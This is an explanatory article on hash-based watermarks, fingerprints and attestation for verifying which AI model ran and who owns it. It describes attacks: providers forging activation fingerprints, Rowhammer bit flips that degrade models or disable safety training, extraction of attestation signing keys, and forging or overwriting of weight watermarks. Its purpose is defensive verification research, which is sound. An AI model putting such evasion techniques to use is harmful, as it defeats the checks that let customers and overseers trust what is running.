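# Hash-based watermarks and fingerprints for AI models and their runs

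## What can be marked when a model runs, and how hashes do it

Hash-based watermarks and fingerprints are marks that let someone check, after the fact, which AI model a computer ran, who owns that model, or whether it produced a particular answer. A hash is a short value computed from a larger piece of data. Software distributors have long published hashes next to their downloads so users can confirm that a file arrived intact. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to check this way because most customers never have the model file. A company runs the model on its own servers and sends back only text. The model's arithmetic also often gives slightly different results from one run to the next.

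Several groups want such checks anyway. A company that sells access to a model, the provider, can save money by secretly serving something cheaper than it advertises. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list changes a provider might make: computing with fewer bits per number (quantization), compressing the model's working memory, pruning or merging its weights, or adding instructions that the customer never sees. Model owners worry that someone will copy their weights and sell the model under another name. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers two rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development, each of which would want to know what the other's data centres were computing.

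### One request, from weights to text

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for the capital of Peru. The server has already loaded the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from files on disk into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. It splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists pass through the model's layers in order, and each layer combines them with its own weights to produce new lists. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and all the activations of one run make up its execution trace. The model uses the last activations to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Lima", lower for "Cusco" and very low for "because".

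A sampler then picks one token. Most serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the largest total (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). The random numbers come from a seeded generator, so anyone with the same scores and the same seed gets the same token. At temperature zero, there is no noise and the sampler picks the token with the highest score. The server appends the new token and runs the layers again for the next one until the answer is complete, then sends it out.

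Each of these steps offers something to hash, or something that a hash can steer.

| Step in the execution pipeline | What a mark can use |
|---|---|
| Loading the weights | The weight files themselves, or a secret pattern that the owner trained into the numbers |
| Reading the prompt | A secret question to which the owner taught the model an odd answer |
| Computing the layers | Selected activations, or the whole execution trace |
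| Sampling a token | The choice of token, steered by a secret key, or the seed, for a later comparison |
| Sending the output | All the data that enters and leaves the machine |

Keeping the raw data instead of hashes would take a lot of storage. Ong and colleagues calculate that for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each on Llama 3.1-70B, the last layer's activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes.

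### Exact hashes and tolerant ones

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The related function SHA-224 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a value that begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a value that begins 619cba8e and differs from the first in 111 of 224 bits, about as many as a value drawn at random would. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two inputs match, but not how similar they are.

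SHA-256 is hard to reverse. By brute force, finding an input that produces a given value takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and finding a collision, meaning any two inputs that share a value, takes about 2¹²⁸. The function scrambles its input in 64 rounds. The best published collision attacks work on 38 of those rounds, in theory, and take about 2¹⁰⁴ steps. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so the announcement does not formally rule out weaknesses in hash functions. They did say that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, which is some reassurance because one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions.

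A Merkle tree applies the same function to data in many pieces. Suppose a weight file is split into four blocks, A, B, C and D. The owner hashes each block, then hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two values into one, the root. Someone who trusts the root can check block C without seeing the rest of the file. The owner provides C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B, and the checker recomputes the root and compares it with the trusted one. This takes two extra hashes for four blocks and 20 for a million, because each level of the tree halves the number of values.

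A commitment fixes a value now so that it can be revealed and checked later. Suppose a provider wants to commit to its answer to a yes-or-no question and reveal it next week. It publishes the hash of "yes" followed by a long random number. Next week it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. The provider cannot switch to "no", because it would need a second input with the same hash. The random number hides the answer until it is revealed. Without it, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. A Merkle root is also a commitment, and it covers every block beneath it.

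All of these methods require exact equality, whereas a locality-sensitive hash gives nearly equal inputs nearly equal codes. A toy version computes three bits from a list of four numbers. The first bit is 1 if the sum is positive, the second is 1 if the first and third numbers add up to more than the second and fourth, and the third is 1 if the first two add up to more than the last two. Otherwise, each bit is 0. The list (3.1, −0.4, −2.2, −1.9) has the code 011, and so does the slightly different list (3.12, −0.41, −2.19, −1.9). An unrelated list, (−0.7, 2.5, 0.3, 1.1), has the code 101. A tiny change can still flip a bit if the list's sum is very close to zero, so a verifier, the party that checks the run, counts the differing bits and tolerates a few. This tolerance makes the check less secure, because many different inputs share a code and an attacker can find one of them far more easily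 than with SHA-256.

### Three questions and two kinds of attacker

A watermark is a mark that someone deliberately adds before the model or text is released. A model's owner can train a pattern into the weights that only a secret key reveals, and a provider can bias the model's word choices in a way that someone with the key can later detect. A fingerprint is an identifier taken from the model or run as it already is, so the checker needs access to whatever they want to identify. The simplest example is the hash of a weight file. Researchers use these terms loosely, and some call a planted secret question a fingerprint.

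People want such marks so they can check whether a file is the right one, whose model it is, and whether a particular model produced a given answer. A cryptographic hash is enough for the first check, which only concerns the file's bits. It is useless for proving ownership, since a thief who changes a single weight gets an entirely new hash. An ownership mark has to survive further training, pruning and quantization. But a mark that survives quantization cannot reveal that a provider has swapped the advertised model for a quantized copy, so checking which model produced an answer requires evidence from the run itself.

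The attackers want different things too. A thief wants an ownership mark gone. He has the weights in hand, can retrain or prune them for as long as he likes, and wins if the owner's test comes back empty while the model still works well enough to sell. Defenders try to make removal so damaging that the stolen model loses its value. A dishonest provider gains nothing by removing evidence, because a missing fingerprint would give it away at once. It wants to forge evidence of a run that never took place. (Ownership marks attract forgers as well, people who claim to have found a mark of their own in somebody else's model.)

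Karvonen and colleagues describe how a provider could forge activation fingerprints. The provider produces a text by any means, feeds it through the correct model, and hands over the fingerprint of the resulting activations. The fingerprint matches perfectly, but it proves only that the model can process the text, not whether the model wrote it.

### Why exact hashes of activations usually fail

Hashing a run's activations with SHA-256 usually fails as a way to fingerprint the run, because a verifier who repeats it can get a different hash even when everyone is honest.

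Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Language models commonly use bf16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the mantissa (its digits). An implicit leading 1 brings the total to eight significant binary digits. As a result, bf16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512.

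Now add 256, 1 and 1. The sum 256 + 1 should be 257, which bf16 cannot represent. It lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule sends a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, in this case 256. Adding the second 1 runs into the same tie and lands on 256 again. If the two 1s come together first, they make 2, and 256 + 2 is 258 with no rounding at all:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

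The order of addition can also change the sum when some of the numbers are small. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16. The result is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 if they are not. In fp32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, those two sums agree, but adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders still gives results that differ in the last bits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding eight numbers whose true sum is zero in shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

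An activation typically comes from a sum of thousands of products. A GPU computes such sums quickly by splitting them among many small processors and then combining the partial results. A program called a kernel determines the split, and a different split can change the last bits of the activation.

On a busy service, the main reason a customer's answers vary is the other customers' requests. Providers process many requests together in a batch, and the kernels divide the work according to the batch's size. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, but one row of numbers gave a different result alone than it did in a batch of 2,048 rows. Since traffic sets the batch size, the customer sees answers vary for no visible reason. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation and follows the numerical differences from layer to layer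 until they change the tokens. In a Thinking Machines experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature zero on the large open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, the other requests in the batch can influence which sub-networks a token reaches. Cankaya saw no sign of that in tests where the results depended on the number of other requests in the batch but never on their content.

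The type of GPU also affects the output. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), with the software held fixed, outputs always matched bit for bit between machines with the same type of GPU, and never between an A100 and an H100, two generations of Nvidia chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared a single layer on three GPU types, using identical inputs, 32-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's standard kernels. Wherever two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output values differed, but none by more than about five millionths of the output's scale. This is nearly the worst case for an exact hash, which fails to match even though the differences are too small to matter.

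Cankaya separated the remaining causes by changing one condition at a time on Nvidia hardware:

- **Individual cards.** Swapping one A100 for another changed nothing.
- **Kernels.** A minor update of Nvidia's CUDA software left every bit in place, but the step from version 11.8 to 12.1 moved the activations by 1 to 5%.
- **Parallelism.** Giving each GPU its own set of layers made no difference, because every sum then stays on one chip. Tensor parallelism, which splits single layers across several GPUs, does affect the bits.
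- **True randomness.** It turned up only in certain kernels for integer-quantized models, where the processors add their partial sums in whatever order they happen to finish.

Most of the variation is therefore not random, and someone who knew every condition could reproduce it. But *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) gives a reason for caution in relying on this, because it reports that computed results can vary even when the hash of the stored weights does not. Ten separate registrations of one model gave identical fingerprints of the weights, yet the tokens differed in 4 of 20 repeated runs on the same input, and the kernel responsible has not been identified.

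Tiny differences can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another, and the two answers differed from that word on. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

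Ong and colleagues raise this problem against VeriSplit, an earlier scheme that hashes activations into a Merkle tree using a cryptographic hash. A designer can address it by switching to a locality-sensitive hash, or by removing or recording every source of variation so that exact hashes match. Cankaya and Cooper and colleagues show that the second approach is possible on the Nvidia GPUs they tested.

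### Why checking costs less than generating

To compare fingerprints, the verifier runs the claimed model again on the recorded prompt and answer. This step, called replay, takes less GPU time than the original run. In the original run, the model has to write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the GPU must fetch all the weights from its memory (about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model in bf16), and it spends much of its time waiting for them. A 500-token answer takes roughly 500 such fetches.

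The verifier already has all 500 tokens. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the verifier can feed in the prompt and answer together and compute every position at once, with a single fetch of the weights. Karvonen and colleagues put the resulting throughput at three to five times higher. The gain is far less than 500 times largely because providers already share each fetch among a batch of customers.

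The shortcut also adds noise. Processing 500 tokens in one pass multiplies matrices of different shapes than processing them one at a time, so the GPU may use different kernels and round differently, even on the same machine.

The speed of the parallel pass also helps forgers. A forger can generate the text with a small model and run the large one only for the parallel pass. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that a provider who fakes activation fingerprints must run the correct model anyway, and so do the computation it was trying to avoid.

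### Counting the errors

An honest replay rarely matches the run perfectly, so the verifier scores the distance between them and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that set off the alarm. If 10 of 1,000 honest runs do, the rate is 1%. The false negative rate is the share of dishonest runs that do not set it off. If 30 of 200 runs with a substituted model raise no alarm, the rate is 15%. For an ownership mark, a false positive means claiming a model that never carried the mark.

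A stricter threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. A verifier who checks a million honest answers a day at a 1% false positive rate will wrongly accuse the provider 10,000 times a day. Karvonen and colleagues therefore average the scores of many tokens before they judge.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of dishonest runs caught against the share of honest runs flagged, over all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Suppose three honest runs score 1, 2 and 4, and three dishonest runs score 3, 5 and 6. The dishonest run scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every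 dishonest run above every honest one has an AUC of 1.

A detector can have a high overall AUC and still do badly at the strict thresholds that a working system needs, so Karvonen and colleagues report the AUC at a false positive rate of 1%, where 0.5 again means chance. Even a detector that raises no false alarms in 1,000 honest test runs could have an actual false positive rate of about 0.3%.

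## Exact hashes of the weights: hash trees, HASHTAG and DeepAttest

Rounding makes exact hashes of activations unreliable, but it does not affect stored weights. A weight file is a fixed string of bits, so unaltered copies have the same SHA-256 hash on any machine. It is harder to ensure that the server uses the hashed file. An operator could swap the file after the check, or an attacker could alter the weights in memory, and a remote customer would not see either change.

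### A hash tree behind every disk read

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from secure hardware, built Modelwrap, a tool that checks weights as the server reads them. Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Anyone can repeat these steps for a public model and confirm that the root belongs to the published weights. If the weights are private, customers can still confirm that the root stays the same from day to day.

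A Linux component called dm-verity receives the root hash at start-up. When the server software requests a block, dm-verity reads it from the disk, hashes it and checks the hashes up the tree to the root. If any hash does not match, the read fails, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The server software needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013.

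In an image of 2²⁰ blocks, or about 4 gigabytes, checking one block takes 20 extra hashes if the tree joins hashes in pairs. Modelwrap's wider tree takes three, although each covers more data. A hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into one 4-kilobyte block, and each step up the tree divides the number of blocks by 128. The hashes of the 1,048,576 data blocks fill 8,192 blocks, the hashes of those fill 64, and the hashes of those fit into one, whose hash is the root. The tree is about 0.8% of the image's size (1/128 + 1/128² + …), which is what Tinfoil measured.

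Tinfoil took less than 14 minutes to prepare the image of Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, and needs to do this only once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the model is loaded, the checks add no overhead, because the weights are in GPU memory and the server no longer reads the disk.

Tinfoil decided against the simpler method of signing the files and verifying the signature once after the download, because whoever controls the host machine could change the disk between the check and the load. For slow devices, dm-verity has an option to verify each block only the first time the system reads it, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, this detects only tampering that happened while the system was offline.

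Other designs hash all the weights at start-up. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a loader checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against expected hashes before the server may load the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing such hashes on the GPU, whose many processors can hash different parts of a large model at once.

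### Bit flips in memory

A check at load time cannot detect later changes. Attackers can make such changes without touching the file by using a method called Rowhammer, in which they access one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen flip can reduce a language model to nearly random guessing. *LM-Fix*, by Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), cites attacks that disable a model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips.

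*GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated Rowhammer on Nvidia's GPUs, using it to cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair single flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues got around that defence in *GPUThor* (2026). On four workstation cards with error correction off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At such rates, two or three flips sometimes land in the same small group of bits, which is more than error correction can repair. On a card with error correction on, they used such errors to gain full control of the system. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the GPU, which a cloud customer sharing it already has.

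### HASHTAG: signatures checked during the run

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) proposed hashing the weights in memory while the model runs. Before deployment, the owner computes an 8-bit signature for each of a few layers and stores the signatures on the chip, where a Rowhammer attack can't change them. During each run, the device recomputes the signatures and compares them with the stored ones. If any differ, the user replaces the loaded model with a clean copy.

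The signature is a Pearson hash, a simple function from 1990 that uses a table T of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. It starts with h = 0 and takes in the layer's 8-bit weights one at a time. For each weight x, it replaces h according to the rule

h ← T[h ⊕ x]

where ⊕, the exclusive or, gives a 1 wherever the bits of the two numbers differ. The last h is the signature. The owner chooses a secret order for reading the weights, and this order serves as the key.

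A toy version with 2-bit weights shows how an attack can go undetected. Let T map 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 0, 3 and 1. For the weights 1, 3, 2, the successive values of h are 0, 1 and 1, so the signature is 1. If an attacker changes the first weight to 0, the values become 2, 0 and 3, and the signature changes to 3. Changing a single weight always changes the signature, because every step is reversible and so different values of h stay different when the later weights are unchanged. But if the attacker also changes the second weight from 3 to 1, the values are 2, 1 and 1, and the signature is 1 again.

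Only one of the four possible values for the second weight hides the first change. With 8-bit weights, only one in 256 does, so an attacker who changes several weights in a layer without knowing the order escapes detection with a probability of about 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar found the same rate in simulations. If 10,000 devices each suffered such an attack on one hashed layer, about 39 would raise no alarm. Repeating the check would not detect these attacks, because the same altered weights always give the same signature.

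If the attack changes two hashed layers, the chance of missing it falls to 1 in 65,536. For l layers the chance is (1/256)ˡ, which the paper mislabels as a lower bound on detection. A second pass with another table would make a 16-bit signature and give the same 1 in 65,536 chance for a single layer. None of this protects against an attacker who learns the table and the order. They could find a change that restores an 8-bit signature in at most 256 tries.

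To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers that an attacker is most likely to choose. The attack that Javaheripi and Koushanfar studied mostly flips the signs of weights, so they estimate how much changing a weight from p to −p would change the model's loss, a measure of its error. The weight moves by 2p, so the loss changes by roughly 2p times its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. They score each weight by (p × gradient)² and each layer by the average of its five highest weight scores. They use five because the attack rarely hit a layer more than about five times.

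The HASHTAG paper tests the method on six image classifiers, with 50 runs on each of an attack that searches for the most damaging bits. The attack needed an average of 90 bit flips to bring VGG11 below random guessing, but only three for MobileNetV2. With one hashed layer, HASHTAG caught every attack on VGG11. On MobileNetV2, it caught 96.2% with three hashed layers and all of them with five. There were no false positives, and intact weights cannot trigger one. Each layer needs 257 bytes of storage, 256 for its table and one for its signature, and the checks took less than 1% of the running time.

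These detection rates are less reliable than they look. Fifty runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, the attack was not designed to avoid the hashed layers, and an attacker who knows which layers are hashed can flip bits in the others.

HASHTAG was also designed for small networks. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes scanning billions of weights as too demanding for small devices. Tahmasivand and colleagues avoid the scan by running a fixed test input of about 200 tokens through the language model and comparing the final layer's output with a stored copy. Flipping a bit almost anywhere in the weights tends to change that output. Their method detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips, and increased running time by 1 to 7.7%. It can also repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer from stored reference data. Because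 the comparison is exact, an update that changes the GPU's rounding would presumably require a new stored output.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores the repair data in the weights. It computes error-correcting bits for the most sensitive layers and uses a secret key to hide them in the low-order bits of layers that tolerate small changes. On a small image classifier, 500 chosen bit flips reduced accuracy to 10.1%, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. Across ten vision models and ten language models of up to 13 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits flipped. This assumes that the flips hit the protected layers and not the ones that hold the repair data.

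### DeepAttest: a mark that unlocks the device

HASHTAG protects a model's owner from outside attackers, while DeepAttest, from 2019, protects a device maker who wants its hardware to run only models it has approved. Chen, Fu and colleagues call the DeepAttest mark a fingerprint, but they embed it in the weights, so it is a watermark in the usual sense. The device checks for the mark in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system.

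In the marking stage, the maker gives each device its own code, for example 0010111. It turns every 0 into −1 and uses the results to combine seven secret perpendicular vectors, u₁ to u₇, into one:

f = −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇

It then averages the weights of a chosen layer over one dimension to get a shorter list w, and trains the model for a few more rounds with an extra penalty in the loss:

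L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, X is a secret random matrix, MSE is the mean squared error, and γ sets the penalty's strength. Large networks have many sets of weights that work about equally well, and the penalty steers training towards a set where Xw is close to f. In four image classifiers, the mark changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The attestation stage begins when a model starts, when the operating system detects a change in the model's memory, or when a secure timer runs out. The device pauses the model, copies the marked layer into the trusted environment and computes Xw there. The product of Xw with u₃ should be near +1, which decodes to a 1, and the product with u₁ should be near −1, which decodes to a 0. The device lets the model run only if every bit of the code matches the stored one.

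With one check per 100 images, the delay averaged 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a GPU. The GPU figure comes from a simulator, because no GPU with a trusted environment existed then. Running the entire model inside the Intel processor's trusted environment took about 12 times as long as running it outside.

Chen and colleagues simulated unauthorized and damaged models by adding random noise to the marked layer, and even small amounts produced wrong bits. They also considered an attacker who overwrites parts of the model's memory with his own data. The device stores the weights in shuffled order, so he cannot tell which blocks carry the mark. If a tenth of the blocks are marked, the probability that 50 consecutive blocks include no marked one is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. They calculated that an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the memory escapes detection at most one time in ten.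 They did not attempt a forgery, but argued that searching for the secret matrix, vectors and code would take too long.

A pass means less here than with a hash. Changes too small to flip a bit of the code go unnoticed, as do changes to unmarked layers, which held almost 90% of the weights in these tests. (Marks for proving ownership, such as NeuralMark's, turn this tolerance into an advantage because they have to survive fine-tuning.)

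Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, extended the idea to language models of 1 to 15 billion parameters on Arm processors, the type in most phones. They mark each layer's output for certain secret inputs, so the trusted environment can test any layer separately. By default it tests a few random layers after every 100 tokens. If an attacker has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and each test covers 4, the chance of escaping detection is 61% for one test but only 0.7% for ten in a row. The tests caused an average delay of 8 to 9%. Unmarked models matched 56 to 81% of the mark's bits by chance, but none of their layers matched completely. The scheme relies on privileged system software to ensure that the model being tested is the one answering the user. Otherwise an attacker could keep an approved copy just for the tests.

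### How a remote customer can trust the hash

All of these checks happen on the machine itself. The operator can use them to see which weights are on the disk or loaded on the server, but a remote customer only receives a message with the result. A dishonest provider could copy the expected hash from a public website and send it with answers from a cheaper model.

Hardware attestation replaces the provider's word with a signature from the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how it works on AMD's server processors, where the trusted environment is a whole virtual machine:

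1. When the virtual machine starts, a separate security processor inside the chip measures its initial memory, which means hashing the contents.
2. The security processor puts this measurement and its own firmware version into a report, and signs the report with a key that is unique to the chip.
3. The customer verifies the signature with certificates from AMD, and compares the measurement with the one that the published software should produce.

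The measurement covers only what is in memory at start-up, before the server loads the weights. Tinfoil therefore puts the root hash in the operating system's start-up settings, which are part of the measurement. The signed report then shows that the machine can read only weights that match the root. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes another method, in which the server hashes the weights after loading them and adds the hash to the report. The customer can trust this hash because the report also identifies the server's code, which is open to inspection.

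The GPU needs its own attestation report. According to NVIDIA, its attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. It does not identify a model, so the link to the weights has to come from the virtual machine. Intel (2026) offers a service that verifies both reports together.

To tie an answer to the weights, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up. For each answer, the trusted environment then signs a statement covering the weights' hash, the input, the provider's standing instructions and the output. This helps because a server could load the right file and then quantize the weights in memory or add hidden instructions, and the weights' hash would still match. The customer therefore needs to know what the server's code does as well as which weights it loaded.

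### What attestation assumes

The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a signing key. (Cryptographic proofs tied to committed weights, such as FlashProve's, are meant to remove the need for this trust.) In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed two ways to extract these keys.

AMD derives its signing keys by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, more times for older firmware. Firmware can therefore compute the keys of older versions by hashing further, but not those of newer versions, because it would have to reverse the hash. On the first generation of processors with this design, Shen and Qin used a known flaw to run their own code on the security processor, then exploited missing write protection to extract the seed. With it, they could forge reports for any firmware version. The attack requires control of the host machine and its firmware,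 which a dishonest operator already has, but not physical access.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer Intel and AMD processors that became public in 2025. The attack uses a device that cost less than $1,000 and sits between a memory module and its slot. These processors encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). By watching for repeated values, Chuang and colleagues worked out an Intel key from a fully updated machine and signed forged reports with it. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer while their own workload ran unprotected. Intel told them that a software update cannot fix the encryption in current processors. Both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what these systems should withstand.

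How much this matters depends on who has access to the machine. A provider who rents servers in a guarded data centre would struggle to attach such a device, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes pairing it with a second report, signed by the cloud company, which shows that the machine is in one of its buildings. The customer then has to trust the cloud company instead of the provider. This is reasonable when the two are independent, but it helps little in Cankaya's scenario of rival states, where the party under inspection owns the building.

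## Watermarks in the weights derived from a key: NeuralMark and PoLO

Hardware attestation helps when an operator wants to prove which model it is running. Someone who sells a stolen model does not want to prove this, so the owner needs evidence in the weights. Early weight watermarks survived fine-tuning and pruning fairly well, but a thief could produce equally good evidence that he owned the model.

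### Forging and overwriting a plain watermark

Uchida and colleagues proposed the first weight watermark in 2017. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes how it works and two ways to defeat it. The owner averages the weights of a layer into a shorter list w̃ and makes a secret key K, a table of random numbers. To read one bit, the owner multiplies w̃ by a column of the key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. A training penalty like DeepAttest's writes the owner's watermark into the weights.

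Suppose w̃ is (0.4, −0.3) and the key has the columns (1, 2) and (2, 1). The first column gives 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.2 and the second gives 0.5, so the watermark is 01. A thief who wants the same weights to yield 10 can claim that his secret key has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give 0.4 and −0.3.

This forging attack doesn't change the model and takes almost no work, because a thief can fix any column that gives the wrong bit by reversing its signs. When Yao and colleagues made up random watermarks and searched for keys to fit them, the keys matched 100% of the bits. The owner and the thief then both have a key that fits, and a verifier cannot tell which key came first.

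In an overwriting attack, the thief makes up his own key and watermark, then trains the model a little longer with a penalty that pushes the weights to carry his watermark. The two watermarks usually require different values from the same weights, so the new one can erase the old one. The thief can also make his penalty much stronger than the owner's.

### How NeuralMark ties the mark to the key

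NeuralMark, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, takes away the owner's freedom to choose a watermark, and with it the thief's. The owner fills a key K of 256 columns with random numbers and hashes it with SHAKE-256, a standard hash function whose output can have any length:

b = H(K)

The 256 bits of b are the watermark. The owner can tie it to a text, such as a company name, by hashing the text along with the key. A thief can no longer adjust a key until it fits, because even the smallest change to the key gives a completely different watermark to match.

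The watermark also determines which weights carry it. The owner writes the weights of one layer in a row, repeats the watermark beneath them to the end of the row, and keeps only the weights above a 1. The next round does the same with the weights that remain. With 16 weights and the short watermark 1010, the first round keeps weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and the second keeps 1, 5, 9 and 13. A thief whose watermark is 0110 gets weights 3, 6, 11 and 14, none of which carry the owner's watermark.

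Yao and colleagues use four rounds for image classifiers and ten for language models. About half the bits of a hash are 1s, so four rounds leave roughly a sixteenth of the weights. If two people's selections are independent, only about 6% of the weights in one should also be in the other.

The owner then averages the selected weights in groups to get the list w̃. This average pooling protects the mark because fine-tuning moves some weights up and others down, so averaging cancels much of the change. In a test of aggressive fine-tuning, 96.9% of the bits survived with pooling and 81.6% without it.

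To write the mark, the owner trains the model with the loss

L = Lₘ + λ · Lₑ(b̃, b), where b̃ = sigmoid(w̃K)

Lₘ is the ordinary loss for the model's task. The sigmoid function turns each product into a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as a 1. Lₑ, the binary cross-entropy, measures how far these values are from the watermark. If a bit should be 1, a value of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1 and a value of 0.1 adds about 2.3. λ controls the strength of the mark, and Yao and colleagues set it to 1. On one image classifier, the extra computation raised the time for a pass through the training data from 23.6 to 25.2 seconds.

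In a dispute, the owner gives the key to a trusted verifier, who needs access to the suspect model's weights. (An owner who can reach the model only through an API has to rely on planted questions instead.) The verifier hashes the key, selects and averages the weights as the owner did, and reads the bits. The claim succeeds only if the watermark is the hash of the key and at least 88.29% of the bits match (227 of 256).

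For a random key, each bit matches with a probability of one half. The chance of at most 29 mismatches is the number of ways to get 0 to 29 bits wrong, divided by the number of all possible watermarks:

P = (1/2²⁵⁶) · Σ C(256, i), for i from 0 to 29

This comes to about 1 in 2¹²⁹. A forger who tried a trillion keys a second for the age of the universe would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The calculation treats the bits as coin tosses, which is right for random guessing but less clearly right for a cleverly built key, since the bits the verifier reads depend on the same hash they have to match.

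Yao and colleagues show that if the owner could pick a secret set of weights separately from the watermark, a thief could forge a claim. The thief takes as his key a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so that multiplying by it changes nothing, and hashes it. For each 1 in the hash he picks a positive weight from the model, and for each 0 a negative one. When he presents these weights as his secret selection, the mark passes both checks. NeuralMark prevents this because the hash determines which weights are selected.

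### How well the mark survives

Yao and colleagues marked 11 image classifiers and two small GPT-2 language models, each with a different architecture, and could read every bit of the mark in all 13. The classifiers' accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points in either direction, about as much as one would expect from training the same model twice. One GPT-2 model lost about one point on BLEU, a standard measure of text quality, and the other gained slightly.

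The evidence on attacks is narrower. It covers only AlexNet and ResNet-18, two image classifiers that are small by current standards.

**Fine-tuning.** All 256 bits of NeuralMark's watermark survived when Yao and colleagues retrained the models on a different set of images. The plain watermark kept at least 92% of its bits. When they retrained only the marked layer and the final classifier, the plain watermark kept as little as 70%, while NeuralMark still kept 100%.

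**Pruning.** Setting 40% of the marked layer's weights to zero at random left all the bits readable and the model still usable. At 80%, 99.2% of the bits were still readable, but the model's accuracy had dropped below 10%, too low to be of use to a thief.

Ten random forgeries matched an average of 49% of the bits, about what coin tosses would give. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about a forger with a better strategy.

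**Overwriting.** The table shows results for a ResNet-18 that a thief retrains for 100 passes through new data while adding his own watermark. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

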